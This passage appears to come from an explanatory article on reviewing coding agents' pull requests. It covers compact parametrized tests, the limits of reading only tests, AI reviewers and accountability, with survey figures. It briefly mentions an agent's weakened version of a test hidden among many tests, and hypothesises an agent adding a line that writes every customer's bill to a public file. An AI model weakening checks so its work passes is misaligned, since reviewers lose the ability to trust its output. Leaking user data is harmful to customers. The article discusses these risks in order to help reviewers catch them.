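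The 68% means that maintainers rejected almost a third of the patches their own projects had once merged. In an older study cited by Wu and colleagues, 35 professional developers judged whether 189 patches were correct, with five opinions on each patch. All five agreed on only 118 of them. A test can settle some of these disagreements by replacing an opinion about what the code does with a result everyone can see, but reviewers still have to judge whether the code is easy to read and belongs in that part of the program.

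### Large test diffs

Tests take time to review too. If a fix as short as the one for `split_bill` comes with 60 tests, reading them at 30 seconds each takes half an hour, and a reviewer could easily miss the weakened version of `test_three_people` among them.

It is often possible to get the same protection from a much shorter diff. If the tests differ only in their inputs, the agent can put the inputs in a table and write the check once:

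```python
import pytest

@pytest.mark.parametrize("total_cents, people", [
    (100, 3),    # one cent left over
    (8640, 7),   # the reported bill, two left over
    (100, 6),    # four left over
])
def test_leftover_cents(total_cents, people):
    check_shares(split_bill(total_cents, people), total_cents, people)
```

Each new case then adds one line to the diff, and the comment explains why it is there. The agent should also leave out any test that catches no fault the others miss. Saved copies of a program's output can run to thousands of lines, so they should go in a separate commit with the command that produced them. The reviewer can run that command, confirm it gives the same files, and read only a sample. But if tests use the saved copies as expected results, somebody has to check what changed in them.

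Shortening the tests also has risks. Moving 20 old tests into a table produces a diff that shows all 20 as deleted, and the reviewer has to read carefully to check that every case survived. That kind of tidying needs a separate pull request. A table can also gain so many columns and conditions that the test becomes as hard to understand as the program.

It isn't clear that agents' pull requests are generally larger than people's. Most respondents to the LeadDev survey said pull requests had grown, but *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites conflicting studies, some of which found that agents' pull requests were smaller and more focused.

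### Reading only the tests

If the tests state what the program must do, a reviewer could approve the tests without reading the code. Some people already work almost like this. In the survey described by Kerner, 11% of respondents mostly checked that AI-generated code ran and passed its tests. Another 58% said they understood the code's intent but not every detail, and only 26% were very confident that they understood it as thoroughly as human-written code, even though 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code.

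The case for relying on tests is strongest when they are thorough, other people wrote them, and the code is easy to replace. The web page parser that Stenström's agent wrote met these conditions fairly well, with thousands of tests from an independent suite. Osmani thinks the right amount of review depends on what happens if the code breaks, how long it will be used, and how many people need to understand it. Someone working alone on a new program without users can reasonably rely on tests and other automatic checks.

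In most other cases, the reviewer also needs to read the code to find behaviour that nobody thought to test. The tests for `split_bill` pass whether or not the function contains the two harmful lines about groups of zero. They would also pass if the agent had added a line that recorded every customer's bill in a public file.

METR's results are also evidence against reading only the tests. Many of the maintainers' objections were about code quality, which matters mainly to whoever changes the code next. How strong this evidence is remains unclear, because untidy code might do less harm if another agent makes the next change. METR thought this somewhat unlikely in 2025, because good structure and documentation seem generally useful as a project grows.

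Some evidence supports METR's view. Schmalbach describes SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extended their own earlier programs. The programs' structure deteriorated in 77% of runs, and no agent completed any problem from start to finish. Telling the agents to write cleaner code limited some of the early damage but didn't stop the decline. These results are a reason to keep reading the code of any program that has to last, though they don't prove that the poor structure caused the failures, and newer agents may cope better.

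### Agents as reviewers

Many teams try to keep up by having agents review code. According to Kerner, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on agents to review code that those same agents wrote. In another 2026 report, LeadDev found that 28% of respondents used AI tools for code review, up from 17% the year before. The two surveys asked different questions, so comparing the 47% with the 28% doesn't show how fast the practice is growing.

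An agent doesn't get tired and can read every line of a large diff. Osmani has Claude Code or Codex sort the incoming pull requests for his open-source projects, and says this has changed how he spends his time. Harjot Gill, who runs CodeRabbit, told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes go out without human review. CodeRabbit counts the defects each engineer introduces. If an engineer releases risky changes without asking for a review, a person reviews their changes until their record improves. Gill sells a review tool, but his own company takes the risk of skipping human review.

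The main objection is that a model may miss the same problems in review that it missed while writing the code. The analyst Paul Nashawaty told Kerner that he wouldn't let the agent that wrote the code make the final check. A different model might notice different problems, although two models can share a misunderstanding. Review agents may also focus on the wrong problems. Studies cited by *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that review agents' comments on agents' pull requests focus more on style than on deeper concerns.

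In the LeadDev survey, 74% of respondents said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags. This check removes false alarms but doesn't catch bugs the AI reviewer missed. To find those, somebody has to read a sample of the changes it approved.

Automatic filters can also discard correct patches. Wu and colleagues describe a comparison of two programs that screen patches before a person reads them. Without a filter, the top-ranked patch was correct in 176 cases. One filter reduced this to 127 because it rejected many correct patches. The other raised it to 185 and cut the number of patches people had to inspect from 609 to 537. Both filters were older tools, not language model agents, but a team that uses an agent to reject pull requests should also count the good ones it rejects.

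An agent's review is more useful if it comes with something the team can run. For each bug it reports, the reviewing agent should supply a test that fails on the change and quote the sentence in the requirement that supports the expected result. For the first version of the `split_bill` fix, it might submit this:

```python
def test_zero_people_keeps_total():
    assert sum(split_bill(100, 0)) == 100
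```

The test fails because the shares sum to 0 instead of 100. It can't go into the suite, since an empty list of shares can't add up to 100, but it shows the reviewer in one line that the money disappears. With a comment such as "consider handling edge cases", the reviewer would have to find that out themselves. Some valid objections, such as one to a confusing name, can't be written as tests, so the agent should list those separately.

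Gill's rule for the final decision is to sort changes by how they could fail and how far the damage would spread, regardless of who wrote them. If a change affects payments, permissions, database structure or interfaces that other programs use, an engineer responsible for that part of the program should review it. The bill splitter handles payments, so a person should read even a two-line fix. An agent's review and the test suite are usually enough for a change to a button's colour.

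Someone also has to be accountable for each change. Kerner reports that when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and a program merges it, 48% of respondents would hold the person who requested the change accountable, and 14% the person who approved it. Only 22% said their organisations track defects that reach users. A team that hands reviews to agents needs to track these defects by who or what approved each change, to know whether it has handed over too much.
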